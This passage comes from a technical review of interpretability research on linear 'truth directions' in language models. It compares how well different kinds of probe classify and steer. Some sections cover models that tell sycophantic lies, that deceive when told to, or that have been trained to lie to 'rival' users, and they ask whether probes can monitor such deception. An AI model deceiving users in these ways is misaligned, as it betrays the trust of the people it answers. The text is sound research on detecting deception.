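where Σ is the covariance of the activations within each class and I is the identity matrix. A small λ corrects strongly for features that vary together, which helps a probe. A very large λ makes the correction negligible and leaves the difference in means.

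They repeated the comparison at ten depths in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, for truthfulness and sentiment. In 59 of the 60 combinations, the directions that steered best were at least as close to the difference in means as those that classified best. For sentiment, a direction partway along the series steered 27 to 56% more strongly than the difference in means itself, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when the probing and steering texts matched.

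Logistic regression doesn't always steer badly, either. In the instruction conflicts, Balp-Straffon and colleagues found that the covariance-corrected direction separated the outcomes best but barely steered. With it, the model obeyed the developer in 15.6% of coherent responses, compared with 13.2% without steering. They also fitted logistic-regression directions on four kinds of conflict, such as past versus present tense, and steering with the average of the four raised obedience to 53%. With somewhat weaker steering, the average gave 39.5%, while each of the four alone gave 11 to 26%. They did not steer with the plain difference in means, so their result doesn't show whether it would have done better.

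### Why a more accurate direction can steer worse

On the 13B model, adding "smaller than" statements to the "larger than" ones made the probes more accurate on translations but weakened steering with the difference in means, a result Marks and Tegmark call surprising. The steering effect fell from .71 to .26 one way and from .79 to .53 the other. Adding negated sentences to the city statements raised the effect from .77 to .85 and from .90 to .97.

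A little arithmetic suggests what happened. When two sets are the same size and each is half true, the difference in means of the combined set is exactly the average of the two separate differences:

δ(both) = ½ δ(larger) + ½ δ(smaller)

If the model's answer responds roughly linearly to a push, the effects average in the same way. For the effect to fall from .71 to .26, the effect of the "smaller than" direction alone would have to be 2 × .26 − .71 = −.19, which means it would push false translations slightly further towards FALSE. For the opposite push, the same calculation gives .27.

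This fits what Marks and Tegmark saw when they plotted the activations. In the 13B model, true and false "larger than" statements separated along one direction and "smaller than" statements along nearly the opposite one. Some feature other than truth must therefore correlate positively with truth in the first set and negatively in the second. This feature appears to have accounted for .45 of the original .71. The direction fitted on "larger than" alone steered well partly because it included this feature, and making it a better truth direction removed that contribution.

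In the 70B model, the two sets separate along a common direction, and the effects hardly changed when Marks and Tegmark combined the sets (.67 to .66, and 1.01 to 1.03). The linear assumption is rough, since probabilities can't rise above 1. Steering with a direction fitted on the "smaller than" statements alone would test the explanation directly.

### The direction fitted on likely text

The last two rows of the table come from text that isn't about facts. Marks and Tegmark had an earlier LLaMA model write passages and ended each one with either the most likely next token or the hundredth most likely. The difference in means between the two kinds of ending gives a direction for likely text without using truth labels. On the 13B model, this direction scored .70 and .54 on the translations, not far below the direction from cities.

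The "likely" direction both classified and steered the translation statements, the only set on which Marks and Tegmark steered. It therefore doesn't fit the "no–yes" row of the earlier table, which is for directions that can't sort statements in new domains but can steer them. It was a poor truth probe on many other sets, and on some it did worse than chance. But a correct translation is usually also the likeliest ending to the sentence, and for these statements the correlation between truth and the probability that the 70B model gives the text is .95.

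The result therefore raises a doubt about the other directions. The correlation between truth and likelihood is .85 for city statements, so a direction fitted on them could partly track how likely the text is, which would help it steer on translations. For negated city statements the correlation is −.63, so adding them should weaken any contribution from likelihood. The steering effect increased when they were added, which gives some reassurance.

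Negated translations would better test whether a direction represents truth or likelihood. "The Spanish word 'carne' does not mean 'meat'" is false but has a likely ending, and across such statements truth and probability correlate at −.89. Adding a direction that represents truth should move the model's verdict on false negated statements towards TRUE, while adding one that represents likelihood should move it towards FALSE or have no effect. Marks and Tegmark ran their steering experiment only on the affirmative translations. They showed causal transfer from several sources to a single target domain, so their results don't establish causal generality across many domains.

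### A reproduction three years later

In *MURANO*, Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026) reproduced one of the strongest results while testing their software for this kind of experiment. They again steered the 13B model's verdicts on translations, using the difference in means from cities and their negations. They obtained .88 and .98, compared with the original .85 and .97. Probe accuracy varied more, with one of 24 comparisons differing by 10.5 percentage points.

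The reproduction uses the same model, fitting statements and target as the original, so it supports the original measurement but does not extend it to new domains. It covers only steering with the difference in means and does not check the comparison with logistic regression.

The reproduction also shows that the intervention is large. Bayat Makou and colleagues added the whole vector at two tokens around the full stop, in every layer from 8 to 14. The residual stream carries each addition forward, so by layer 14 the activation has received seven additions, each large enough to move the average false statement in the fitting set to the average true one. The layers in between may undo some of this, but an effect near 1 still doesn't show that a shift the size of the natural difference between true and false statements would change the verdict.

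### A study in which the difference in means came last

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested 16 models of about 3 to 14 billion parameters and found the opposite ranking. Their three datasets cover city locations, the uses of medicines and word definitions. Besides true and false statements, each contains statements about invented things, such as the city of Staakess in Marbate, which no model could have learned about. They compared four kinds of direction:

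- The difference in means between true and false statements.
- TTPD, which fits one direction for truth and a second for whether the sentence is negated.
- A support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier, fitted here to separate true statements from both false and invented ones.
- sAwMIL, their own method, which separates the same groups but learns from every token in the statement instead of only the last.

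Their intervention starts from an unfinished statement, such as "The city of Riga is in". At the last token they push the activation along the direction at one layer, once forwards and once backwards. They then measure how the push changes the log-probability of the correct ending, "Latvia", and of a random ending of the same length. The quantity of interest is

β = (change for "Latvia", forwards − backwards) − (change for the random ending, forwards − backwards)

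Subtracting the second bracket removes any effect the push has on all endings equally. Pairing each of the 16 models with each of the three datasets gives 48 configurations, and an intervention counts as successful in a configuration if β differs significantly from zero. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad set the size of the push to 1 or 3 standard deviations of each probe's own scores.

| Direction | Successes, dose 1 | Successes, dose 3 | Effect size, dose 3 |
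|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 7 of 48 | 24 of 48 | 0.155 |
| SVM | 28 of 48 | 34 of 48 | 0.334 |
| TTPD | 32 of 48 | 40 of 48 | 0.411 |
| sAwMIL | 33 of 48 | 41 of 48 | 0.439 |

The effect size is the absolute value of β divided by the spread in the data that the analysis leaves unexplained. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad call it the "normalized interaction effect", or NIE. Marks and Tegmark use the same abbreviation for the share of a gap, so their .77 can't be compared with Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's 0.155. Because the effect size ignores the sign of β, a push towards "true" that made "Latvia" less likely than before, relative to the random ending, would also count as a success.

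All this steering used directions fitted on the same dataset that was being steered. In the public code, under the account name carlomarxdk, an intervention requires a probe fitted on the same model and dataset. A separate program tests probes on other datasets, but only for classification. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad conclude that only sAwMIL finds directions that are robust, transferable and causally relevant. Here, "transferable" refers to classifying statements in new datasets, and "causally relevant" refers to steering within the dataset that supplied the direction. Their experiments don't test whether a direction fitted on statements about cities would change a model's output on statements about medicines.

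These results show that a direction can steer judgments on the dataset it was fitted on without transferring well as a classifier. TTPD steered almost as well as sAwMIL, although it transferred poorly to the other datasets.

### What could explain the opposite ranking

Marks and Tegmark change how the model judges a finished sentence, while Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad change which ending it retrieves for a sentence that is not yet true or false. A vector that encodes the verdict on a finished sentence may have little effect on an unfinished one such as "Riga is in". Results from the older kind of test, where the model judges finished sentences, support this explanation. In *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), steering along difference-in-means directions switched the model's True or False label in almost all cases for every model family except Qwen.

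The interventions also differ in strength and location. Marks and Tegmark steered the whole group of activations over the end of the statement, which they chose because patching there changed the answer. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad steered one token at one layer, chosen from the five layers where the probe classified best, but the best layers for classifying are often poor ones for steering. Tripling the steering strength raised the number of successes for the difference-in-means direction from 7 to 24, so at least some of its failures came from steering too weakly.

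Neither point explains why TTPD did so much better than the difference in means in the same test. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad fitted both on the last token of true and false statements, leaving out the invented ones, and steered both in the same way. The main difference is that TTPD finds its truth direction by least-squares regression of the truth labels on the activations. Given enough data, this regression yields the same direction, apart from its length, as the covariance-corrected one at the probe end of Sadeghi and Becker's series. In their experiments, that direction steered truthfulness worse than the difference in means.

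The strength of the interventions may be responsible. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad scaled each intervention by the spread of the probe's scores. For the difference in means, they computed those scores along the covariance-corrected direction, but their intervention formula adds the uncorrected one. An intervention of one "standard deviation" can therefore be much stronger for one probe than for another. They subtract the general shift in probabilities but, unlike Sadeghi and Becker, don't make the interventions equally disruptive.

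The datasets mix affirmative and negated statements, which may also affect steering. A difference in means fitted on both is the average of the vector for affirmative statements and the vector for negated ones. If these two vectors point in partly opposite directions, as they did for number comparisons in the 13B model, their average can steer weakly even when it classifies well. TTPD treats negation separately and may avoid this problem.

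Sadeghi and Becker's experiments give better evidence of how the fitting method affects steering, because they hold the side effect constant. Directions near the difference in means steer better, but these experiments also steer within only one dataset at a time. The evidence here on transfer between domains still comes only from Marks and Tegmark's single target set, where directions that classified translations about equally well closed from 7% to 85% of the gap between FALSE and TRUE in the same model.

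## Do domain-general directions steer better than domain-specific ones?

The comparisons so far vary the method used to fit a direction. Ying and colleagues kept the method fixed and varied how many domains the direction covered. They extracted some directions that separate true from false in many domains and others that do so in only one, then steered the same model with both kinds. The broad direction made the model slightly worse at preferring correct answers to factual questions, while most of the narrow directions made it slightly better. This suggests that classifying well across domains is not a good sign of steering well.

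Both effects are small, and the experiment lacks several checks that would show what caused them.

### Where truth probes transfer and where they fail

Five of the study's domains consist of claims that are true or false in different ways.

| Domain | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides | A triangle has four sides |
| Empirical | Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes | Humans have 24 pairs |
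| Logical | 99 < 100 | 99 < 90 |
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly | Peter Pan cannot fly |
| Ethical | A wrong act, followed by "This is wrong" | The same act, followed by "This is not wrong" |

The false claims use a mixture of negation, changed quantities and substituted facts, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting the word "not".

The other two domains involve lying. To collect sycophantic lies, Ying and colleagues first asked the model multiple-choice science and mathematics questions to find out its own answers. They then repeated each question with a biography of an expert user who preferred a particular option. They counted a response as a sycophantic lie if the model dropped its own answer and agreed with the user, which Llama-3.3-70B did 8.5% of the time. In the matching honest case, the user prefers the answer the model had already given. The expectation-inverted cases resemble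 prompts that tell a model to deceive, and they test whether a probe tracks literal truth or honesty in context.

Probes transferred well among the five types of claim. For example, one fitted on definitional claims had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical ones. But probes fitted on other domains scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying, barely better than guessing. Still, a single probe fitted on all the domains did well on each, so there is one direction that separates true from false across all of them.

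Yoo and Skapars (2026) reached a similar conclusion with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. They restricted a probe to a few principal components of its training data, the directions along which the activations vary most. With the right components, the probe did nearly as well on three new deception datasets as probes trained on those datasets. The training activations already contained the information needed for transfer, but an unrestricted probe relied on other directions.

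### Two probes can give the same scores and point in different directions

Ying and colleagues also found a formula that predicts how well a probe will transfer. Let a be a probe fitted on one domain, b a probe fitted on a second domain, and Σ the covariance of the activations in the second domain. Their measure, the Mahalanobis cosine similarity, is

similarity = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb)

This measure is the correlation between the two probes' scores on statements from the second domain. It accounted for 98% of the variation in AUROC between pairs of domains, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine between a and b. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) extends the result to three models and 24 datasets, where it accounts for at least 93% of the variation in every condition.

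The covariance matters for reading because activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others. Two probes can differ greatly along the quiet directions and still give nearly the same score to every real statement. Steering, however, can move an activation in any direction, including the quiet ones. Adding αa to an activation changes the score of probe b by

α a·b

and Σ has dropped out. For most pairs of domains in the study, the ordinary cosine between the probes was close to zero, even where transfer was nearly perfect. A push along the definitional probe would therefore barely change the score of the empirical probe, although the two sort statements almost identically.

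This arithmetic removes one reason to expect steering to succeed, because agreement between two probes on natural activations is weak evidence of what happens after steering changes those activations. It doesn't show that steering would fail, since a probe's score is not the model's own truth judgment.

### How to extract general and specific directions

To obtain both kinds of direction from the same activations, Ying and colleagues used a procedure they call Stratified INLP. It builds on iterative nullspace projection, the repeated fitting and removal that Elazar and colleagues used. The steps are:

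1. Fit a logistic-regression probe on statements from all the domains together, and scale its weights to length 1. This gives the first general direction, v.
2. Remove that direction from every activation by directional ablation.
3. Fit a new probe on what remains, remove its direction too, and repeat until there are enough general directions.
4. With all the general directions removed, fit a probe on each domain alone, and repeat the removal within that domain. These probes give the domain-specific directions.

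Every direction is perpendicular to those removed before it, so a specific direction has no component along any general one.

The first general direction's classification accuracy ranged from 85% on logical claims to 100% on a test in which a model conceals insider trading. Later general directions also did well across domains. Each domain-specific direction was highly accurate in its own domain but close to chance in the others.

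To get such narrow directions, Ying and colleagues added a step between steps 3 and 4 that removed directions shared by only some domains, such as definitional, empirical and fictional claims. The paper's main text lists 14 removed directions in total, but an appendix caption gives 21.

Much of the truth information seems to lie in this middle range. A separate experiment erased everything a linear probe could use to classify statements in one domain. Probes fitted on the other domains still classified their own domains perfectly, but they now transferred to some domains and failed on others. In a model of these results, directions shared by three to six domains had the most capacity. The steering test, however, compares only a general direction with domain-specific ones.

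### The steering test

The target was SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,024 factual questions with checked answers, which supplied none of the directions. For each question, Ying and colleagues paired the correct answer with a distractor of the same type taken from another question, such as one person's name with another's. They measured the answer margin,

log P(correct answer) − log P(distractor)

and then measured it again while steering Llama-3.1-8B. The push was −2 times a direction, added to the output of layer 15 at every token.

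For this test they ran Stratified INLP again on the five types of claim, the sycophancy data and several sets of factual statements from earlier studies. They steered with 14 domain-specific directions and one general direction.

| | Average change in margin | Change where the model was most confident in the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Domain-specific directions | +0.05 | about +0.10 |
| General direction | −0.07 | about −0.11 |

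The second column covers the 10% of questions with the highest starting margins. Steering had almost no effect on the 10% with the lowest starting margins, where the model favoured the distractor.

These changes are small. Suppose the model assigns the correct answer three times the probability of the distractor, or 75% of their combined probability. A change of +0.05 multiplies the ratio by e^0.05, or about 1.05, and raises the correct answer's share from 75% to 75.9%. A change of −0.07 would instead lower the share to 73.7%. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their interventions changed the model's confidence but did not reliably flip its answers.

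The two kinds of direction also changed the margin in different ways. The effective domain-specific directions mostly lowered the distractor's probability and left the correct answer's unchanged. The domain-general direction raised both probabilities, but raised the distractor's by more.

The general direction's average effect was larger in magnitude than that of the specific directions, but it had the wrong sign. Small pushes usually have roughly linear effects, so a push of +2 along the general direction might well have raised the margin by about 0.07. It would then have steered better than the average specific direction, but finding out which way to push would have required the target questions.

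The sign also needs checking because a coefficient of −2 pushes towards truth only if the fitted vectors point towards falsehood, a common convention in work on detecting deception. The sign makes no difference to erasure, since removing v and removing −v are the same operation, but in steering it determines which of two directions helps. The account of the experiment gives only this coefficient and doesn't state which way the vectors point.

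### Could the pushes have changed confidence in general?

The reported pattern could arise even if none of the directions affected how the model represents truth. Suppose a push makes the model's output probabilities slightly flatter, so that unlikely answers become a little less unlikely. Multiplying every log-probability by 0.99 has this effect. A correct answer with a log-probability of −3 moves to −2.97, and a distractor at −10 moves to −9.9. Both rise, the distractor by more, and the margin falls from 7 to 6.93, a change of −0.07. (Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 lowers both numbers equally, so it doesn't affect the margin.)

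Suppose another push sharpens the probabilities slightly, by a factor of 1.007. The correct answer falls by 0.02 and the distractor by 0.07, so the margin rises by 0.05. In both cases the change is proportional to the starting margin, so it is largest where the model is most confident and is zero where the two answers are equally likely.

The starting values of −3 and −10 are invented, but the pattern matches what Ying and colleagues observed for both kinds of direction. A simple test would use pairs of wrong answers, one of which the model rates as more plausible. Sharpening would widen the gap between them, but there is no obvious reason why a push towards truth would.

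The experiment also didn't test random directions as a control. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), the model fabricated answers 6.2% of the time on one set of prompts without steering. At the strongest setting, six random directions produced rates between 3.1% and 11.8%. A direction extracted from the model's spontaneous deception, applied with the sign meant to suppress deception, raised the rate to 35.8%. So random directions can improve or worsen a model's behaviour, and a fitted direction can have the opposite of its intended effect. Without knowing how far random directions move the SimpleQA margin, it's hard to tell whether the averages of +0.05 and −0.07 are specific to truth directions.

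Using a single coefficient also makes it hard to judge how strong the push is. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, the typical length of an activation in Gemma-2-9B grew from 83 at layer 8 to 860 at layer 40, so a push of length 2 would be 2.4% of an activation's length at layer 8 and 0.2% at layer 40. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by scaling each direction as Marks and Tegmark did, so that one unit covers the gap between the class averages. They then tested coefficients from −2 to 2. Scaling general and specific directions this way would show whether one kind steered better only because its push covered more of the distance between true and false.

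The choice of layer may also favour some domains. Poulis and colleagues found that truth directions emerge in earlier layers for factual statements than for reasoning tasks. A general direction has to classify logical claims as well as facts, so it may steer best at a different layer from a direction fitted only on facts. Testing only layer 15 does not rule this out.

### Sycophancy in the general direction

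Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction did badly because it mixes factual truth with sycophancy, while SimpleQA tests only factual knowledge. The sycophancy-specific direction reduced the margin even more than the general one did, which supports this explanation. If it is one of the 14 specific directions, as the description implies, the other 13 must have averaged about +0.06 or more.

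This explanation attributes the failure to the data used to fit the general direction rather than to its generality. Fitting another general direction without the sycophancy data would test it. If that direction raised the margin, the original failure would be weak evidence about whether a direction shared by many factual domains can steer. Marks and Tegmark's results give some reason to expect a higher margin, since their difference-in-means direction steered truth judgments about translations better when negated sentences were added to the city statements used to fit it.

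Researchers disagree about whether sycophancy belongs with the other domains. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, argues that models detect a user's mistake with the same attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between tokens) they use to detect any false statement. Across twelve models, 40 to 87% of the most important heads for sycophancy were also among the most important for judging facts. Probes fitted on sycophancy prompts classified factual statements with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 in three models, but only 0.61 in a fourth.

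Pandey argues that Ying and colleagues found weaker transfer because their probes can pick up features peculiar to one task, and recommends using the difference in means instead. But the probes that produced the 0.83 to 0.85 results also used logistic regression on whole activations, so the fitting method can't fully explain the gap. The more basic difference is in the data. Pandey's sycophancy prompts contrast users who state a wrong answer with users who state a right one, before the model has replied. Ying and colleagues' data contrast the model's own replies, some of which contradict its earlier answers. Recognising that a user is wrong is close to an ordinary judgment of truth, so a probe for it should transfer more easily.

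Pandey also tested whether removing a direction from one task affects the other. In Mistral-7B, ablating the direction between true and false factual statements reduced the measure of sycophancy by a modest 14%. When the sycophancy direction was ablated, the gap between true and false factual statements grew to 1.11 times its original size. A probe fitted on sycophancy prompts in the same model had classified factual statements with an AUROC of 0.84, so classification transferred from sycophancy to facts without a matching causal effect. However, the probe and the ablated direction came from different fitting methods, so they may not be the same vector.

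### Is the general direction a sum of specific ones?

Ying and colleagues suggest that general directions are sums of domain-specific ones, and that only the domain-specific ones influence the output. This would explain why a direction could classify in every domain but fail to steer. The earlier example of a direction pooled from many domains shows how such a sum can classify perfectly and steer weakly.

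The general direction can't be a sum of the specific vectors they tested, however. Stratified INLP makes each specific vector v_k perpendicular to the general vector v, so v·v_k = 0 for every domain. If v were a sum c₁v₁ + … + c_Kv_K, then

v·v = c₁(v·v₁) + … + c_K(v·v_K) = 0

But v has length 1, so v·v = 1. The sum is impossible whatever the coefficients.

On a more charitable reading, each domain may have an original truth vector u_k, and v may be a sum of these. The tested vectors would then be what is left of each u_k after removing v. We can calculate what steering should do if there are 14 perpendicular domain vectors, weighted equally as in the earlier example. For questions whose answers depend only on the first domain, we can define the effect of a push along u₁ as 100%.

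| Direction of an equally long push | Effect |
|---|---|
| General direction | +27% |
| What is left of the first domain's vector | +96% |
| What is left of any other domain's vector | −7% |

The specific direction for the matching domain steers best, as the proposal requires. The general direction also helps, while each of the other 13 specific directions does slight harm.

In this example, the average effect of the 14 specific directions is exactly zero, because subtracting the general direction from every domain vector leaves vectors that sum to zero. Any help from some directions must therefore come with equal harm from others. This holds whatever mixture of domains the questions depend on, and even if the model responds negatively to the sycophancy vector, which could make the effect of the general direction negative. Yet the measured average was +0.05, and most of the specific directions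 helped.

The example shows that superposition alone doesn't predict Ying and colleagues' results, and that a negative effect needs another cause, such as the sycophancy data or a general change in confidence. It doesn't refute every version of their proposal, because real domain vectors may overlap and they removed ten general directions, so their specific vectors needn't add up to zero.

The fitting method may be another cause. All these vectors are the weights of logistic-regression probes, which adjust for interfering features as well as tracking truth. A probe for many domains has more interference to cancel, so less of its length may lie along anything the later layers use. Bajwa and Poesio found that the best fitting method varies with the behaviour. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, logistic regression was better for reading deception and the difference in means was better for steering it,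 but the reverse was true for sycophancy. They attribute the reversal partly to the data. A ranking of general and specific directions based on one fitting method, using data that mix sycophancy and facts, may therefore not hold with another method.

### How specific were the specific directions?

Taken at face value, the steering results show that some directions can steer outside their own domain even though they classify only within it. These directions changed the model's answers on SimpleQA, which was not the home domain of any of them. This would put them in the "no–yes" row of the table in the opening section.

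That reading assumes the directions can't classify answers to SimpleQA questions, which the near-chance scores don't establish. Ying and colleagues measured those scores on the domains that supplied the directions, after removing the directions shared by subsets of domains. For the steering test, they describe a run with ten general directions and five per domain, but don't mention removing directions shared by subsets. The "specific" directions could therefore still have contained whatever the factual domains had in common beyond the ten general ones. The two effective directions they name came from statements about general facts and chemical elements, which resemble SimpleQA questions much more than they resemble ethical claims or sycophantic replies.

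Someone could check this by appending the correct answer and the distractor to each question, recording the activations, and calculating each direction's AUROC between the two. If a direction raised the margin but had an AUROC near 0.5, that would be evidence that a direction can steer outside its own domain without classifying there. A high AUROC would mean that such a direction does both outside its own domain, so calling it domain-specific would be misleading.

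The domain-specific directions also worked on questions they weren't fitted on, so a close match between the fitting data and the target can't explain their success. A fairer test of specificity would include targets from several domains, such as logic and ethics, to see whether each direction steers best in the domain it was fitted on.

### Other comparisons of broad and narrow fits

*The Truth Was Never Gone* provides the closest independent comparison and reaches a similar ranking in a very different setting. In its main experiments, the prompt tells the model whether an "access flag" is 0 or 1, and an allied or rival user then asks for the value. The model has been either prompted or trained through rewards to tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite value.

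One probe was trained to read the flag from conversations with allies only, and another from conversations with both groups. The groups stand in for domains here, although they differ in whom the model is talking to, not in the kind of truth.

In the main comparisons, the probe fitted on both groups classified the flag perfectly when the model was answering rivals. The probe fitted only on allies often classified it backwards, with an AUROC as low as 0.000 in the last layer. Yet the ally-only direction changed the model's answers to rivals more than the direction fitted on both groups did. For trials where the flag was 1, the table gives the share of truthful answers under a positive push minus the share under an equally strong negative push.

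| Model and task | Push, relative to typical activation length | Fitted on allies only | Fitted on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 32, instructed | 0.34 | +0.452 | +0.125 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 24, instructed | 0.46 | +0.984 | +0.427 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, layer 32, reward-trained | 0.27 | +0.036 | 0.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 32, flag must be inferred | 0.35 | +0.037 | −0.004 |

These pushes were much stronger than the ones in the same study that had no visible effect. At layer 24, even stronger pushes along either direction completely determined the answer, so the broader direction had a weaker effect but could still steer the answer.

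The ally-only direction may steer better because it lies closer to the answer the model is about to give, which would also explain why it classifies truth backwards with rivals. With allies, the true value and the value the model should report are always the same, so a probe fitted on allies may follow either one. With rivals they are opposites, so a probe fitted on both groups has to follow the true value. When the model had to infer the flag, pushing along the ally-only direction moved it towards a particular answer rather than towards telling the truth, making truthful answers more common for one flag value and less common for the other.

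The two directions also had to differ for one to steer better. In Gemma-2-9B, they were almost identical at layers 8 and 16, with a cosine above 0.98, and had similar effects. The ally-only direction steered better at layers 24 and 32, where the cosine fell to 0.77 and 0.60. At layer 40 the cosine fell further, to 0.54, but neither direction had much effect, perhaps because only two layers remained to process the change.

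Ablating the direction did not establish whether the model uses the flag. Removing the probe's direction at layer 32 left the model's behaviour unchanged, but a new probe could still read the flag perfectly, so the ablation had not removed the information.

In other cases the broader direction steered better, as with the average of four directions that Balp-Straffon and colleagues used on conflicting instructions. Ordinary steering, which adds the same amount of the averaged direction to every activation, raised obedience to the developer to 53%. Setting each activation's component along that direction to a fixed value instead raised it to 52%.

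Averaging could help if the later layers respond to all four directions in every conflict, as in the second version of the pooled-direction example. These experiments concern instructions rather than truth, and they test steering on the same kinds of conflict that the directions came from. Still, they show that a broad direction isn't necessarily weak.

### General directions for monitoring, specific ones for intervention

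Ying and colleagues conclude from their results that general directions may be good enough for monitoring a model, while reliable intervention seems to require domain-specific ones. Their advice on monitoring is better supported, because a probe fitted on all the domains classified each of them well. They add that a broadly trained probe may still miss new kinds of deception, and recommend fitting on the most varied data available.

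The advice on intervention is based on a difference of 0.12 in the average answer margin, from one small model and one set of factual questions. Following it also requires choosing a direction before knowing which domain a question belongs to, or building a separate system to recognise the domain. With effects this small, the wrong direction could worsen results more than the right one improves them, as the sycophancy direction shows.

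A stronger test could use the same model and procedure to fit two general directions, one with the sycophancy data and one without. It would add and subtract each direction at several strengths, compare the effects with those of random directions of the same length, and cover factual, logical and ethical questions. If the general direction fitted without sycophancy data helped on all three kinds of question, generality would no longer seem to be the reason for the original failure. If it still did harm where the domain-specific directions helped, the case for separate tools would be much stronger.

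## Does a direction still work when the surrounding text changes?

A statement usually follows a premise, a retrieved document or a long conversation. The earlier text changes the statement's activation and can also change how later layers process that activation. Context can therefore alter both the probe's score, d·h, and the effect of steering, d·∇m(h), for the same statement.

Most of the evidence concerns the score. Few studies have tested causal generality, which requires steering along one fixed direction in more than one context.

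### How a premise changes the score

Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested probes on statements that follow related statements. In one example, the prompt asks whether New York's shortest days fall in December or June. It then gives the premises that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is in that hemisphere's winter. It ends with a hypothesis that names one of the two months as the correct answer. The premises support December and contradict June, so they should raise a probe's score for the December hypothesis and lower it for the June one.

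Some probes were fitted on hypotheses alone and others on hypotheses that followed premises. The table shows the average probability of truth that these probes, applied to Llama-2-7B, gave to hypotheses about school science.

| Fitted on | Method | No premise | Supporting premise | Supporting premise, marked incorrect | Contradicting premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses alone | Logistic regression | .50 | .78 | .59 | .24 |
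| Hypotheses alone | Difference in means | .49 | .71 | .54 | .31 |
| Premises and hypotheses | Logistic regression | .50 | .92 | .60 | .10 |
| Premises and hypotheses | Difference in means | .50 | .86 | .52 | .16 |

Even the probes fitted without premises responded to premises in the right direction. But when the prompt called a supporting premise incorrect, the hypothesis still scored slightly higher than it did with no premise. For science questions, the model's existing knowledge that the premise is true may override the denial. But Schouten and colleagues also used descriptions of pictures that the model wasn't given. On these, a logistic-regression probe fitted on hypotheses alone gave .67 after a supporting description marked correct and .71 after one marked incorrect. The model had no knowledge of the pictures, so the higher score after a denial looks like an error.

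Irrelevant text also shifted the scores. For the logistic-regression probe fitted on science hypotheses alone, replacing the premise with random characters shifted the score 1.04 times as much as the real premise did, and an unrelated premise shifted it 0.90 times as much. Fitting on premises and hypotheses together lowered these ratios to 0.52 and 0.58. The ratios ignore the sign of each shift, so they can be high even when increases and decreases cancel out on average. Even so, a single statement's score can depend heavily on text irrelevant to its truth.

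### Pushing on the premise

Schouten and colleagues changed the premise's activations in Llama-2-13B while keeping the text the same. They used Marks and Tegmark's method to shift the activations in layers 8 to 14, both at the word "correct" or "incorrect" that ends the premise and at the full stop after it. They then measured the probe's score for the hypothesis that followed.

In the 13B model, pushing affirmed premises towards "false" lowered the scores of entailed hypotheses and raised those of contradicted ones. The largest change was a fall of about ten percentage points for entailed hypotheses. In the 7B model, a supporting premise raised the average score by 22 to 42 points. If premises have a similar effect in the 13B model, the ten-point fall cancelled roughly a quarter to a half of that effect.

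This is evidence that the model uses the direction in inference, because the score is measured at a later token than the push and can change only if attention carries some effect of the push forward. The scores of entailed and contradicted hypotheses also shifted in opposite directions. Both would have fallen if the push had simply made everything after it look false.

Another possible explanation is that the push damaged the premise's activations and so weakened the premise's influence, which would also bring high scores down and low scores up towards .50. Testing a random push of the same length would help to separate the two explanations.

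The bigger limitation is that Schouten and colleagues measured the outcome with the same direction they had pushed along. They showed that the premise's position along the direction affects the hypothesis's position along it, but not that either position affects the model's answer. The model could carry this information forward without using it to answer, as in the earlier example of a copy that later layers don't use. Elsewhere in the study, they compared the probes with the probabilities the model gave to "correct" and "incorrect". Recording those probabilities after the push would have tested whether the push changed the model's answer.

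Using the same direction to push and to measure also makes the fitting methods hard to compare. Every push had the same length this time, so length can't explain why logistic regression had a smaller effect than the difference in means. But each method's effect was measured along its own direction, so the smaller effect could come from a less effective push or a less responsive measure.

### Added text rotates the truth vector

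*How Context Shapes Truth* fits truth vectors with and without context and compares them. The experiments use four models of 3 to 12 billion parameters and material that includes fact-checks, film synopses and legal texts. Each prompt presents a claim and tells the model whether to answer Yes or No. The truth vector for a claim is the activation just before a true answer minus the activation just before a false one.

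In the early layers, the vectors with and without context were almost perpendicular. They became much more alike in the middle layers (around layer 15 in the Llama and Mistral models, and layers 20 to 25 in the two smaller ones) but never coincided. In three of the models, they diverged again in later layers when the passage contradicted what the model had learned in training. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, contradictory passages rotated the vector 13 to 22 degrees more than random or mismatched text did.

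Context usually lengthened the vector as well. In Llama's last layer, the measure of its size rose by 1 to 34%, depending on the dataset. Results were mixed for the other models, and the measure fell by 15% for Mistral on political claims.

Rotation and lengthening would both weaken a direction carried over from prompts without context. Let v be the old vector, v′ the new one and θ the angle between them. If the later layers respond only to movement along v′, then adding v closes this share of the gap between true and false:

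share closed = (length of v / length of v′) × cos θ

If the angle is 60 degrees and the new vector is 1.2 times as long, the share is 0.5 / 1.2, or about 42%. At angles above 90 degrees, the push would have the opposite of its intended effect.

However, the measured angles can't simply go into this formula, because *How Context Shapes Truth* averages the angles for individual claims, while steering normally uses a vector averaged over many claims. If each claim's vector consists of a shared truth part and an equally long random part that changes when context is added, the average angle will be about 60 degrees even though the two averaged vectors point the same way. The measured angles may also be too small. For any one claim, the true answer is the same word with and without context, so both vectors contain the difference between being told to say Yes and being told to say No. This Yes/No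 difference can make the vectors look more alike than their truth parts are.

### Steering works in each context, but with which vector?

The same study also includes steering with difference-in-means vectors. Without context, the best settings switched 98 to 100% of the answers in Mistral, SmolLM and Llama, except for one result of 71%. With context, they switched 100% on every dataset.

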